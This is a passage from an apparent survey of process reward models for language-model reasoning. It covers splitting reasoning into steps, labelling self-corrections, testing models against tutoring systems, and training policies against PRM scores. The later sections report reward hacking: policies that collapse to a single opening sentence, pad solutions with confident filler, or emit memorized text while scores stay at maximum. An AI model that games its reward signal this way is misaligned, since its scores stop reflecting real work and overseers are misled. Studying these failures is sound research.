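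DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, and it added that its own failures didn't show the approach couldn't work. It objected that PRMs brought too little benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning for the computation they needed, though the passage gives no figures. In a later revision of the report, DeepSeek kept all three reasons and was slightly firmer about learned reward models in general. It had first written that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking", as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), and in the revision it called these models "susceptible" to it. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it used the one for helpfulness only briefly, near the end of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

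R1's output helps explain the difficulty with steps. On competition problems from 2024, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, wrote 711. Reasoning this long contains guesses, checks and abandoned attempts. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a wrong step can help if it rules out an approach, so its correctness may not determine what reward it should get.

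### Line breaks, fixed lengths and hesitation

Suppose a language model solves the earlier word problem like this:

> Call the number x, so 2(x + 3) = 10. Expanding gives 2x + 3 = 10. Wait, the 2 multiplies the 3 as well, so 2x + 6 = 10. Then x = 2.

The usual method is to split the reasoning at line breaks, often only at blank lines. Here that puts an error, its correction and the right answer in a single step, so one score has to cover all three. If the model had put each remark in its own paragraph, "Wait" might have become a step by itself. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, found that splitting at blank lines separates connected ideas and produces a great many steps in long reasoning, so they removed the line breaks from their training examples and had a language model redivide the text by meaning.

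A developer can instead tell the model to label its steps, but *PRPO* (2026) warns that this works poorly with models that haven't learned to write such labels. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they required a numbered heading for each step. With two candidates per step and an ordinary PRM, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters got 23.3% of problems right, while one with 7 billion got 47.7%. They blame the larger model's lower score on its tendency to depart from the required format, which left their program unable to read some of its answers. The physics students who seemed to need longer to learn Andes's interface may have been held back in a similar way.

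Splitting a solution every fixed number of tokens works however the model formats its output, but a split can fall inside an equation, such as between "2x +" and "3 = 10". *Think in Sentences* (2026) compares fixed lengths with sentences when inserting markers meant to improve a model's own reasoning. Fixed lengths worked best when they were close to the usual length of a sentence, and sentences worked better still. This is some evidence that sentences are a natural unit for language models, but it doesn't show that a PRM would judge sentences more accurately than fixed-length pieces.

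*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends a step at any token to which the model gave an unusually low probability, with the threshold set so that about 2% of tokens qualify. In the example, a step would probably end at the number after "2x +", where the model has to choose between 3 and 6. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens in the paper's mathematical data were newlines. In programs, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, mostly in those that planned the lines to come.

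These cuts put scores near the model's real decisions. But a step can now end mid-equation, where a person would struggle to label it, so Liu and colleagues labeled steps using completions, as Math-Shepherd did. A mistake the model makes confidently doesn't get its own cut.

The position of the scores mattered very little. When one of Liu and colleagues' PRMs chose among 64 solutions, it was right 90.45% of the time if it scored them at low-confidence tokens and 90.22% if it scored them at five random positions. Another of their PRMs did better at random positions, with 86.96% against 85.82%. Two older PRMs lost only 0.3 and 1.0 points when Liu and colleagues moved their scores from line breaks to random positions. This may be because PRMs partly check the answer, which they can do from almost anywhere near the end. The test didn't change how the training data was divided into steps, so it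 doesn't show that those divisions matter equally little.

Several methods from 2026 cut at high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. They all need a further rule, chosen by the developer, to control step length. *PRPO* cuts at a set number of entropy peaks and keeps them a minimum distance apart. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports that cutting at every high-entropy token made steps far too short, even though these tokens may be where the reasoning branches. Its developers tried a minimum length of 200, but preferred to cut at blank lines because paragraphs keep an argument together. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes cutting at improbable tokens, with a threshold that controls step length.

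### Merging steps

Steps can also be too small. A model may take three lines to restate one idea, and each line counts as a correct step. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, add merged versions of neighboring steps to the training data instead of trying to detect the repetition. They give each merged step the label of its last original step and train the PRM on merged steps before single ones. The PRM still scores new solutions one step at a time.

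Adding merged pairs of steps to the PRM's training data raised average best-of-n accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points in all 12 combinations of language model, training method and test set. When Hu and colleagues merged up to four steps, the gains were less reliable, and one training method did no better than its baseline on one test set and worse on the other. They suggest that large pieces hide how one step depends on the next. Some of the gain from pairs could come from the extra training examples that merging creates, because they didn't add the same number of ordinary steps to a comparison group.

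### A reward for every token

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, avoids choosing boundaries by rewarding every token. It needs no labels except whether the final answer is right. It starts with two copies of a language model, trains one as a reward model and leaves the other unchanged as a reference. The reward for a token compares the probabilities that the two give it:

```
token reward = β × log(trained probability / reference probability)
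```

β is a fixed scale, set to 1 in this example with invented probabilities. Suppose that after "2x +" the reference gives "6" a probability of 0.4 and "3" a probability of 0.6, while the trained copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The reward is then log 2, or 0.69, for writing "6" and log ⅓, or −1.10, for writing "3". The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others, which produces a reward for each token without anyone having judged the token.

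Cui and colleagues report that PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcome rewards alone and did 6.9% better on hard mathematics problems. We can't attribute these gains to grain size alone, because PRIME also updates the reward model as the policy changes, which they found essential.

Token rewards are noisy estimates because one right or wrong answer has to determine hundreds of them. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which such rewards fit the training data as well as an explicit PRM's but often generalized poorly. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) notes that the same word can be a different token after a comma, a period or a dash. Changing the punctuation can therefore redistribute the credit within a step even if the step as a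 whole is worth the same.

More labels don't necessarily help either. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes the reward model behind PRIME, reports no further improvement from adding step-level data.

### Mistakes that the model repairs

Even with sensible boundaries, a PRM can be unfair to a model that corrects itself if its labels, like those of Uesato and colleagues, count everything from the first error onwards as wrong. The sentences of the example make four steps:

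| Step | First-error rule | Allowing for repair | Pair ending at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x + 3) = 10 | right | right | none |
| 2x + 3 = 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Wait, 2x + 6 = 10 | wrong | right | right |
| x = 2 | wrong | right | right |

Under the first-error rule, only one of the model's four steps is right, for a mean score of 0.25. The student who never noticed the mistake and finished with x = 3.5 had one right step out of three, for a mean of 0.33. The rule therefore scores the model lower than the student, even though the model corrected the error and reached the right answer. If the labels allow for repair, the model's mean rises to 0.75. But if the developer aggregates by the minimum instead, both solutions get 0 because each contains the faulty line.

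Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions with right answers. Some contained no errors, and others contained errors that the model had corrected.

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork, 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 79% | 27% |

The figures are the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct. The drop is large for two of the PRMs, but a PRM that approved everything would have scored 100% in both columns and shown no drop. Qwen's good result may partly reflect this kind of leniency, since only about 63% of the steps it accepted in a separate test of single steps were correct. Math-Shepherd's PRM was too strict and accepted only 38% of the correct steps.

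Yang and colleagues address this problem with two labeling rules. A step is labeled wrong if it builds on an error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. A reasoning model applied these rules, and the PRM trained on its labels scored an F1 of 82.8 on single steps, compared with 76.8 for the best of the other PRMs. On the same solutions, these labels also gave better best-of-n results than labels based on completions.

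Completions become less trustworthy as reasoning gets longer. When Yang and colleagues had two models complete the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the number of steps rose. Completions can also hide an error by repairing it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes having a language model check whether each successful completion revised the step being labeled, and counting those that did as failures for that step. In the earlier example, the soft label for 2x + 3 = 10 would drop from 0.625 to 0.

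*The Weakest Link Tells It All* sketches another solution, in which reasoning builds a graph of claims that later steps can edit. Replacing 2x + 3 = 10 with 2x + 6 = 10 removes the error from the graph, so the reasoning is sound again. A scorer would still have to recognize which earlier claim the model is replacing when it writes something like "Wait".

Wang and colleagues' hierarchical reward model is trained on pairs of consecutive steps as well as single steps. A wrong step followed by a correct one counts as a correct pair (see the last column of the table). In a test with human labels from PRM800K, the hierarchical model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 80.0% as the number of candidates for each step increased from 2 to 24, while an ordinary PRM's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7%.

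The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. All these accuracies are multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had about 90 problems. When Wang and colleagues used automatic labels instead, the ordinary PRM also improved with more candidates. With 512 candidates on the 500 problems of MATH500, it reached 68.8% and the hierarchical model reached 73.6%.

The model also probably learned little about repairs from the human labels. These came from PRM800K's first phase, in which labelers continued solutions from steps they had approved, so few real errors should have been followed immediately by a correction. Most of the pairs that count as right despite a bad first step are probably a neutral step followed by a positive one.

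Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, add a score for the whole trace. They first had existing PRMs choose 1,000 traces of long reasoning from 59,000, and then trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on each selection:

| Traces chosen by | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 67.8% |
| Chance | 68.4% |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 77.0% |
| Qwen's 72B PRM, scoring only the final write-up | 77.8% |
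| People | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM | 84.8% |

Qwen's PRM did slightly better when it scored only the tidy solution written after the reasoning. Zou and colleagues think this is because PRMs are trained on such solutions, which rarely branch or backtrack.

ReasonFlux-PRM learns step scores that combine a language model's judgement with each step's similarity to the final write-up and to the step before. For the whole-trace score, a language model extracts the general strategy from the trace, and another model tries to solve the problem several times by following it. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. In the example, the strategy might be to set up an equation, expand the brackets and solve for x. This strategy works, so the corrected slip does not lower the whole-trace score.

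But the student who finished with 3.5 used the same strategy, and her trace could earn the same whole-trace score. Only the step scores, or a separate check of the answer, would distinguish the two. The similarity measure may not help much, since 2x + 3 = 10 looks a lot like 2x + 6 = 10. Zou and colleagues found that giving the whole-trace score more weight raised accuracy on MATH500 from 81.2% to 84.8%, but a still larger weight lowered it to 83.2%. Even with the smallest weight, accuracy was higher than with the traces chosen by people, so most of the advantage seems to come from something else, perhaps training on long reasoning.

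A scorer that over-rewards apparent corrections could do as much harm as one that punishes them. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they mostly confirm it and seldom change it. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from refusals to correct and fake corrections, and finds that the last two come to dominate in the solutions a model writes after its first. A PRM therefore has to check what follows the word "Wait". *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes a reward that does this by giving a reflection credit for being specific or constructive only if it judges the earlier step truthfully.

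### Whether finer scoring levels off

In tutoring, the benefit of finer feedback seemed to level off at about the size of a step. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) comes closest to testing this in language models. Accuracy was 48.0% with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's PRM score, and 53.8% when the method divided that score among the step's tokens according to their influence on it. The last two results used the same PRM, so the extra 3.2 points came from assigning credit more precisely within each step.

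This suggests that the gains don't level off at the step, since the finer division added slightly more than the step scores had. It also fits the earlier suspicion that a policy, unlike a student, can't work out which part of a bad line was wrong. However, the PRM still scored whole steps, much as a tutor might judge a whole line and then underline the part responsible, rather than judging each part separately.

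*ToolRL* (2025) also found that finer rewards helped when training a policy to call software tools. Giving separate credit for the tool's name, its parameter names and their values worked better than giving credit only for a perfect call. But a tool call has fixed parts, much like a tutor's form, so this method avoids the problem of dividing free text.

Other results favor medium-sized segments. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares segment sizes at equal training time and finds a medium size best. Segments half as large allowed more precise adjustments but took so much computation that learning slowed. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) argues on statistical grounds for segments between a token and a whole solution, because there are fewer segments than tokens and so fewer values to estimate. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return* adds that the effects of single tokens are smaller and so harder to measure.

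These are limits of computation and estimation, not of what the learner can use. If finer scoring stops helping only because the scores get noisier or take more computation, better estimates or more efficient computation should move the stopping point, but they would not move a limit like the students'.

There is too little evidence to say that PRMs have a plateau like the one in tutoring, and the best single comparison suggests they don't. Most of the experiments changed the amount of data, the source of the labels or the training method along with the grain size. The test proposed earlier, which scores paragraphs, lines and parts of lines, would avoid these confounds if the same judges labeled the same solutions at every size and the training method stayed the same.

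## Language models tested on tutors' own step judgements

A tutor's interface determines where each step begins and ends, so researchers can test a language model's step judgements on a working tutor without dividing free text into steps. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) connected language models to existing tutors in 223 narrow subject areas. Ten came from Mathtutor, which uses example-tracing, 30 from the Apprentice Tutors, which use rules, and 183 from OATutor, whose problems mostly have a single step. The intended user is a developer who has designed a tutor's screens and wants to use a language model instead of rules.

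The tested models are general language models, not PRMs. But developers use general models to label steps for PRMs, so the models' mistakes can end up in a PRM's training data.

### The tutor as answer key

For each tutor, a program collected partly finished problems and every next action the tutor would accept. An action is a single entry, such as typing 7 in a particular box. The language model received a description of the screen and either judged a given action or produced the next one. The tutor's model of the problem supplied the right answers.

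The group had records of about 15,000 student transactions for the Apprentice Tutors, including real mistakes. It had no student data for the other tutors, so DeepSeek-v2.5, one of the four models tested, generated wrong actions for them. The model also generated extra wrong actions for the Apprentice Tutors.

| Tutors | Language model | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected | Own next step right |
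|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathtutor | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 62% | 36% | 57% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81% | 25% | 36% |
| | GPT-4o | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| | DeepSeek-v2.5 | 60% | 31% | 39% |
| Apprentice | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88% | 22% | 50% |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| | DeepSeek-v2.5 | 82% | 49% | 58% |
| OATutor | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 80% | 39% | 52% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 92% | 11% | 37% |
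| | GPT-4o | 71% | 39% | 51% |
| | DeepSeek-v2.5 | 91% | 17% | 44% |

Weitekamp and colleagues stress that no model rejected more than half of the wrong actions, a rate they treat as chance level. Comparing how often a model accepted right and wrong actions is more informative, because a model that approves nearly everything will reject few wrong actions even if its verdicts are random. On OATutor, Haiku accepted 92% of right actions and 89% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished right actions from wrong ones. On Mathtutor, three of the four models accepted wrong actions more often than right ones.

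Some of this was probably due to unfamiliarity with the interface. In a second experiment, Haiku and GPT-4o worked through problems in the Apprentice Tutors with their earlier attempts and the tutor's verdicts in the prompt. Their error rates fell from problem to problem much as students' did. The researchers suspect that the examples mostly taught the models where to enter answers and in what order, rather than mathematics.

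### When the tutor is wrong

A tutor's rules can also reject good work. *HTN-Based Tutors* (Siddiqui, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Apprentice Tutors break a task into smaller and smaller subtasks until one predicts the student's action. If none does, the tutor marks the action incorrect. The Apprentice Tutors in TutorGym accept only one or two actions at each point.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the models or the tutors were right when they disagreed in TutorGym, but gaps in the tutors' rules can't explain most of the disagreements. Such gaps only make a tutor reject correct actions, so a model that rejected an action the tutor accepted was almost certainly wrong. Models rejected between 8% and 72% of correct actions.

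When a model accepted an action that the tutor rejected, either could be wrong. But a perfect judge would score 50% on the actions the tutor rejected only if half of them were valid. The closest figure from the LISP tutor is for finished programs, where 5% of those it didn't recognize worked. The next-step scores are more likely to be too low, since a model got no credit for a valid step that the tutor's developers hadn't foreseen.

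A cruder answer key can cause far more grading errors. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) measures how often a student solves a new problem after a tutoring conversation. For the same conversations, the success rate was 42.1% when answers had to match the stored answer exactly and 81.3% when a language model calibrated against human judgements graded them. If the higher figure is right, exact matching failed about half of the successful students. Many of TutorGym's tutors are less rigid because they recognize equivalent expressions.

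### Models from 2026

All four models tested in TutorGym date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones. Similar tests suggest that newer models do much better. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support roofs and bridges. A program wrote step-by-step solutions and put one mistake in some of them, such as confusing tension with compression. The models identified the step with the mistake in 90.4% to 100% of the flawed solutions, depending on the model and the kind of mistake.

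Real students' work would be harder to judge. These solutions were neatly typeset in numbered steps, and the mistake was always in step 1 for one kind of error and nearly always in step 2 for the other.

The models differed much more on correct work. In this part of the test, a student insisted that a correct solution was wrong and asked where the mistake was. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5% of the solutions and GPT-6 Astra 96.5%, but GLM-5.3-Flash confirmed only 46.5%. GLM even rejected half of the correct solutions to problems it had solved itself. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't also ask about correct work neutrally, so it's unclear whether models rejected correct solutions because they gave in to the student or because they were too strict. The neutral question matters more for step scoring, since a PRM doesn't have a student insisting that a step is wrong.

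Models that were better at solving problems were not always better at judging solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the truss problems but confirmed only 70.5% of the correct solutions, while GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.5% and confirmed 76%. However, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged ProcessBench solutions much better when they could solve the problem themselves.

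### Marking real students' work

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing why a model and a teacher disagree. Three models marked photographs of handwritten work from two university courses, using the instructors' marking schemes. They agreed with the instructors on 87% to 99% of the items in the scheme, depending on the model and question.

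The group then examined every disagreement. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, 87% of disagreements came from misreading the page and 13% from misapplying the scheme. For the two GPT models, 28% came from misapplying the scheme. Gemini's misreadings often helped the student, because the model sometimes filled in a blurry passage with text that resembled the reference solution.

Some of these errors were the kind a narrow set of rules would produce. A model might reject a rounded decimal where the reference solution had a fraction. On one question, the scheme accepted a vector with all its signs reversed, but GPT-5.1 sometimes marked such answers wrong. So a language model can reject valid alternatives even when its instructions allow them. But Levine and colleagues treated the instructors' marks as correct, so their analysis couldn't reveal any mistakes by the instructors.

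In other cases, models and teachers disagree without either having made a mistake. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) reports that telling models to be generous with partial credit brought every model family's marks closer to the human marks. The models had presumably been stricter than the teachers about how much credit a partly correct solution deserved.

A model's total marks can agree closely with a human's even when some of the judgements behind them are wrong. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 mark students' handwritten answers, in Arabic and English, to a computer graphics exam. On 20 papers, the model's totals correlated 0.97 with AlGhamdi's and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. But it sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the student hadn't shown any understanding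 of the concept, and it was least reliable on drawings.

Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning also remain a problem. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied such answers from real students. A frontier language model detected the flaw more often than a small model trained for the task (84% against 57%), but even the frontier model raised about four false alarms for each correct detection.

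Suppose that 50 of 1,000 correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. The model finds 42 of them but also flags 168 sound solutions, so a teacher has to reread 210 solutions. The false alarm rate is only about 18%, but most of the flags are wrong because there are so many more sound solutions than flawed ones. Anyone who uses a language model to label steps for a PRM has the same problem wherever faulty steps are rare.

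### Teaching a program step rules

Instead of asking a language model for verdicts, a developer can have a program learn explicit rules from a teacher. Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024), in *AI2T*, built an agent that learns this way from an author who needn't know how to program:

1. The author solves a problem in the tutor's interface.
2. For each entry, AI2T searches for a formula that would produce it from the numbers on the screen.
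3. AI2T tries new problems and proposes every next action it considers right. The author marks each one right or wrong and demonstrates any that are missing.
4. AI2T uses these marks to work out when each rule applies, and arranges the rules into tasks and subtasks.

The second stage can be difficult because the same result can come from different calculations. If the author turned 2(x + 3) = 10 into 2x + 6 = 10, the 6 could have come from 2 × 3 or 3 + 3. She can settle this by clicking on the numbers she used or describing the formula in words.

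Ten people, six of them non-programmers, taught AI2T to tutor three-digit addition and then fraction arithmetic. On 100 new problems, the researchers measured completeness, the share of situations in which the agent accepted every right action and no wrong one. This measure is much stricter than TutorGym's because one wrong verdict makes the whole situation count as a failure.

| | Addition | Fractions |
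|---|---|---|
| Agents with 100% completeness | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mean completeness | 98% | 86% |
| Lowest completeness | 89% | 39% |
| Median teaching time | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |

The teaching time isn't comparable with the hundreds of hours that developers have needed for each hour of instruction, because participants received ready-made screens and didn't write conceptual hints or error messages. Still, the rules are the hardest part to program, and most participants had never programmed a tutor.

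The two worst results in fractions came from people who made a mistake while teaching and never found it. An agent that learns a wrong rule applies it every time. Someone could in principle read and correct the rules, but the study didn't show participants the full program AI2T had built.

### How AI2T estimates its certainty

Participants had to decide when to stop teaching AI2T, which helped by showing a certainty estimate for each action. The estimate comes from an algorithm called STAND, which keeps all the good candidate rules instead of choosing one. Suppose a participant has demonstrated only 777 + 777, where every column adds up to 10 or more. "Always carry" then fits as well as "carry when the column adds up to 10 or more". The two rules give different answers for 222 + 222, so AI2T should show low certainty about whether to carry there. Marking the carry wrong eliminates the first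 rule.

In simulations with an ideal teacher, when the agent was 100% certain of an action, it was right 99.8% of the time on addition problems and every time on fraction problems. Changes in certainty were less reliable early on. On addition problems, they moved in the right direction less than half the time during the first 60 practice problems, and the human participants stopped after 9 to 14 problems. However, the simulated agent didn't arrange its rules into tasks, which made addition harder for it to learn.

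Three of the four participants who used the certainty scores to decide when to stop reached 100% in both subjects, compared with two of the other six. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the score users about a quarter of the time.

Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithm further in *STAND*. After 25 graded examples, the conditions it learned were 99.9% accurate for fractions and 99.4% for addition, although they were perfect in only 16 of 40 addition runs. In a harder artificial task, the algorithm was less likely than an ordinary decision tree to repeat a mistake that a teacher had already corrected.

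AI2T gives certainty scores only for actions that it proposes. If a student uses a valid method that the author never demonstrated, AI2T may have no rule for it and therefore give it no score. The author can use the scores to find known rules that need more practice, but not to find missing methods.

### Breadth or guarantees

A language model can mark a truss problem, a computer graphics exam and a page of calculus without anyone writing rules for them, but nobody can list in advance which valid steps it will reject. AI2T's rules can be perfect for three-digit addition, and they always give the same verdict on the same step. But someone has to teach AI2T each subject and supply the basic operations from which it builds its formulas, and the study covered only two subjects.

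More recently, *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp, 2026) extended the range of steps from which a program can learn. Its program matches the corresponding parts of two lines before searching for a formula, so it tries nearby numbers first. The test used steps from algebra, geometry, calculus and vectors, such as 4(2x + 3) becoming 8x + 12. For 87% of the 120 numbers that changed, the program found the intended calculation before any other that gave the same result, compared with 27% for a search in random order. Both searches eventually found all 120 calculations, since each calculation needed only one operation that the program already knew. The program doesn't learn when to apply a formula, which is what AI2T needs the most teaching to learn.

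A language model could also write the explicit knowledge. Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026), in *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, had one model write short, readable items of knowledge for a much smaller model that solved biology problems. After 27 problems the collection had 188 items, but the system could not solve the 28th problem even after 150 attempts. Both models were small, so stronger ones might have got further. The smaller model also uses knowledge that isn't in the 188 items, so the items don't fully explain its answers.

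*LeanTutor* (2026) describes another combination, in which a language model translates a student's proof into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The system gave more accurate and relevant feedback on incorrect proofs than a language model alone, but the test included only proofs it had successfully translated. A translated step that passes the checker is valid, but the translation may not match what the student wrote.

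## Training language models against process reward models

Students' gaming of tutors suggested that a PRM's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to what happens once a policy learns from its scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy on PRM scores alone and recorded how often its answers were right.

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math competition with 30 problems a year. One run used a PRM from Skywork, and the other used Qwen's 7B PRM, which had done well on ProcessBench.

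| | Skywork's PRM, 1.5B | Qwen's PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| What a step score estimates | chance of reaching the right answer | whether the step is correct |
| Score for the whole solution | last step | lowest step |
| Reward during training | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | peaked at 3–4% | fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | elaborate, flawed solutions | one opening sentence |

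An accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem in 30. With Qwen's PRM, the policy eventually answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the collapse fits the prediction, drawn from constraint-based tutors, that a PRM that looks for errors would over-reward text that asserts little. Scoring a reply by its lowest-scoring step also favors short replies like this one.

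Besides what their scores estimate, the two PRMs differed in size, training data and aggregation rule, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### How much of the gain was style

The policy trained on Skywork's scores still wrote what looked like solutions, so the reason their scores had risen was less obvious. Tiwari and colleagues had the policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't been trained on, and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the scores had risen because the reasoning was better, rewording shouldn't have lowered them.

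| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |
| Policy after training, as written | 0.641 |

Training had raised the mean score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style.

The 43% is a rough estimate. Rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by just 0.02 on average, but that test used Skywork's larger PRM. If the smaller PRM is more sensitive to wording in general, the 43% is too high. The other 57% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, either. The policy almost never got a training problem right, and a reworded solution keeps its length and general shape, which the PRM may also favor.

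Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's PRM. When they changed the numbers in a problem but left the solution alone, its score fell by 0.85 on average, so it must have compared the two. However, removing the problem lowered its score by only 0.07. A PRM whose score barely changes without the problem can hardly measure whether a solution is making progress, which may be why it gave the opening sentence the maximum score. The group also found that searching for text that misleads the smaller Skywork PRM could greatly raise its scores for flawed solutions.

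### Stronger policies and easier problems

The AIME is a harsh test because a policy that solves almost none of its problems produces hardly any correct solutions for a PRM to reward. Training against even a very good PRM could therefore have improved the policy only a little. Its accuracy was also too low to drop much. On problems with known answers, developers could use an answer check alongside the PRM.

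Stronger policies can learn a lot before they collapse. Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 20,000 problems of mixed difficulty, with a language model's ratings as the only reward. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, within 2.3 points of the best result with answer checks alone. Then its solutions kept getting longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average rating reached its maximum. By then the policy was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

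Although the judge rated whole solutions instead of steps, the result shows that a collapse doesn't require a tiny policy or impossible problems. The ratings didn't reveal the collapse, so a developer also needs to measure accuracy independently of the scorer.

### Padding a solution

The aggregation rule affects which of a PRM's weaknesses a policy can exploit. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, studied this by editing solutions instead of training a policy. Their program tried 45 edits on each of 107 correct solutions to grade-school problems, looking for any that made the answer wrong but raised the score from Qwen's PRM. When the solution's score was the mean of its step scores, 44 edits succeeded, and the largest gain was 0.294. When the solution's score was the minimum of its step scores, only one edit succeeded.

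Most of the strongest edits put in a wrong answer and then added lines that confidently claimed to check it. Shihab and Afrin tried plainer edits to find out whether the confidence mattered, and found that harmless filler was enough. All 47 successes came from the two kinds of edit that added filler, and none came from the three that only corrupted the solution.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and somebody adds m steps with a mean score of u. The step scores then total kr + mu, so:

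```
change in the mean = (kr + mu)/(k + m) − r
                   = m/(k + m) × (u − r)
```

Adding steps to a solution raises its mean score whenever the new steps average higher than the existing ones. The student's wrong solution from the first example had scores of 0.97, 0.08 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.65. If she adds two empty remarks that score 0.95 each, the mean rises to 0.77. With twenty such remarks, it would be 0.91.

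Adding remarks can't raise the minimum, because the old lowest score is still there. In the example, the minimum stays at 0.08 however many remarks she adds. This assumes that the added text doesn't change the scores of earlier steps, which holds for a PRM that reads from left to right.

The minimum can still rise if an edit rewrites or removes the lowest-scoring step. This probably explains the one success, since inserting a wrong answer can change an existing line. On harder problems from MATH, 19 edits raised the minimum, but only by up to 0.020, and 41 raised the mean, but only by up to 0.232.

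The count of 44 overstates how common the weakness was, because several edits could come from one solution. Only 18 of the 107 solutions had any successful edit, and only nine had one that raised the mean by more than 0.05. A second PRM was much less vulnerable, with a largest gain of 0.005.

Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on successful edits to try to repair it. In their most careful test, they attacked the same 54 new problems before and after fine-tuning, and repeated this three times.

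| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a successful edit | 8 of 54 | 2 to 4 of 54 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| Chance of ranking a right solution above a wrong one | 88% | 92% to 94% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.342 | 0.385 at worst |

The repaired PRM ranked solutions better, but its scores were somewhat less accurate as probabilities, as measured by the Brier score. Padding worked less often, though in the worst case it kept more than half of its original effect. A less controlled comparison had shown a much larger improvement, with successful edits falling from 44 to one. When a tutor's developers add a missing rule, the tutor recognizes that step from then on, but fine-tuning a PRM on examples of a weakness only reduces it. Nobody trained a policy against the repaired PRM, so it's unclear how long the improvement would last during such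 training.

### Blaming the worst step

Training requires credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the result. The usual rule credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame this rule for most reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, gives the worst step's reward to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps nothing.

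Their PRM gives faulty steps negative rewards. With invented rewards for the student's three lines, the two rules work out like this:

| Line | PRM's reward | Credit under the usual rule | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x + 3) = 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2x + 3 = 10 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| x = 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

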